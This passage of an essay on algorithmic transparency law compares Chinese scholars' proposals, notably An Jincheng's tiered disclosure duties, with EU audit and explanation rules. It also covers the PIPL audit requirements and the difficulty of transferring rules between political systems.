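An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023), of the China University of Political Science and Law, answers Shen in *算法透明层次论*. An concedes that other tools could replace transparency if it were only a means of proving fault or improving software, but thinks it also has value in itself. A borrower who never learns why a bank refused them can't change their behaviour or take part in the decision as a person with reasons of their own. An compares such borrowers to the heroine of the film *The Story of Qiu Ju*, who goes from one official to the next because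 she wants an explanation.

An also thinks publicity can restrain companies when the law can't. The main example is Meituan, which An thinks changed its delivery algorithm to protect its image. An doubts that anyone could have proved legal liability. The case only partly supports An's view, because journalists exposed the algorithm and the government also applied pressure. A legal duty to disclose might not have had the same effect.

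An's reply on feasibility is stronger. Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough that a person can trace each step from an applicant's income and debts to the result. For complex neural networks, engineers can use a simpler model to approximate the network's behaviour around one decision, or change one input at a time to see when the result changes.

Mike cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations added afterwards are inadequate for high-stakes decisions because they only approximate what the model did. She wants organisations to use understandable models from the start. An also prefers such models but would not make them compulsory, arguing that the law should not favour one technology over another. Rudin's position seems safer for a model that decides whether people can borrow, at least where a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex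 one.

Instead of one rule for everything, An proposes three degrees of obligation:

- **Flexible rules** would cover the choice of understandable models and the publication of source code. A company could decline, but would have to give its reasons.
- **Intermediate rules** would cover explanations, filings, impact assessments and audits. The procedure would be strict, while the technical content could vary with the model.
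- **Strict rules** would require organisations to tell people that an algorithm is making a decision about them, with serious penalties for silence.

Under the intermediate rules, a company could refuse to explain its whole model if it gave a good reason, but it could not normally refuse to tell a person why they got their result or what would have changed it. The Court of Justice required something very similar two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which suggests that the idea can work in a Chinese legal argument without being copied from a European judgment.

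An finds some of this flexibility in existing practice. An opened an account in the algorithm registry in December 2022 and found that the fields for the model and its training data were optional. Under the registry's user manual, however, providers are supposed to list every dataset, which suggests that regulators may have received less information than the rules imply.

Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (崔冬 and 夏玉配, 2024) take a similar middle position in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*. They consider complete transparency unrealistic and argue for limited disclosure suited to each setting, backed by penalties for improper disclosure. A Chinese-language article translated by CSIS, a US think tank, likewise proposes matching the form of regulation to the type and severity of the harm.

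There is little evidence that Zhang sides with An, though the 2019 article on the right to explanation might suggest it. An cites Zhang's 2021 article on impact assessments only once, to support a claim Shen could also accept, that different models need different measures and therefore different information.

### Audits in Europe and China

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for faults themselves rather than leave this to individuals. Each year they must assess the risks their services pose, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must then reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. They publish the assessments and audit reports, with confidential parts removed, and the European Commission can fine them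 up to 6 percent of their global annual turnover. Its first such fine, in December 2025, was €120 million against the social network X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. Another author, Zhang Feihu (张飞虎, 2023), had recommended this right of access as a lesson for China in *科研人员数据访问权*. In remarks to China Daily about the EU's "regulatory dividends" from social media rules, Zhang Xin didn't assess these duties.

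The PIPL has given audits a basis in Chinese law since 2021 by requiring organisations to audit their handling of personal information regularly. Wang Zhaoyu (2023), in *生成式人工智能视阈下算法审计的制度构建与路径创新*, sees audits as a way to connect fragmented rules. But Liu Guocheng and Yang Lili (刘国城 and 杨丽丽, 2024), in *人工智能时代算法审计的研究态势、运行机制和实践策略*, find that China still lacks standards and workable procedures. They propose that auditors examine who is responsible for the algorithm, its data, its program and its consequences.

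The CAC has since specified part of the audit procedure. Under measures in force since May 2025, an organisation that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must conduct an audit at least every two years. It may use its own staff unless the regulator orders an outside audit. The lender, with data on 1.2 million people, must still conduct regular audits but can set its own reasonable schedule. The audits cover compliance with data protection law, so an auditor could approve the lender's handling of data without testing whether its model is fair to rural applicants.

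*数字平台算法审计*, an article on auditing digital platforms, proposes that state auditors lead, companies' own auditors handle daily supervision, and outside firms certify the results. It also calls for better channels for publishing findings. Putting the state in charge would reduce platforms' influence over their auditors, but it would be less convincing for algorithms that government agencies use.

A different weakness of European audits is that the platforms choose and pay their auditors. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares algorithm audits to the financial audits that changed business in the twentieth century, but warns that audits without clear standards can give false assurance. China could quite easily adopt the yearly cycle and the published reports, but it would still have to specify what counts as failing an audit.

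### Copying rules between political systems

The effect of these measures in China would also depend on who enforces them. *The ‘law of code’* (2025), a comparison of EU and Chinese law on algorithms, finds that the two have adopted similar language and rules on transparency, automated decisions and recommendation systems. But it finds differences rooted in their social and political settings that make rules hard to transfer between them.

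In the SCHUFA case, a loan applicant challenged a public authority in court, and the EU's Court of Justice doubted whether a German statute met European standards. A Chinese applicant can sue a lender that rejects a request made under the PIPL. But Chinese courts can't set aside national legislation, and the CAC, which leads enforcement of the PIPL, also controls online content. The same right to an explanation would therefore probably be more effective against a private lender than against a government agency.

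In *欧盟数字市场治理规则“布鲁塞尔效应”的限度与我国因应*, Zhao Haile (赵海乐, 2023) objects to copying for another reason, arguing that the Brussels effect is weaker than it looks because companies can separate their European business from the rest and apply different standards to each. Zhao thinks China should borrow selectively and guard against the export of European values. Those values are hard to keep out in practice, as An's case for transparency shows. It draws on a 1983 judgment of the German Constitutional Court, which held that people can't decide freely without knowing enough about their situation.

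Zhang's emphasis on local design partly answers the objection. In the 2024 article on fairness, Zhang starts from the principles of anti-discrimination law and looks for common ground between law, ethics and technology instead of adopting a foreign statute. That approach could produce rules suited to Chinese problems, but even a well-chosen list of protected characteristics would not make a government agency reveal how its software works.

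An has a more direct proposal for government agencies. If an agency fines someone without telling them that an algorithm made the decision, the person could ask a court to revoke the fine, and could then demand a decision by a human or by a more transparent algorithm. An argues that Chinese administrative law already provides the grounds, because using an undisclosed algorithm is a serious procedural defect.
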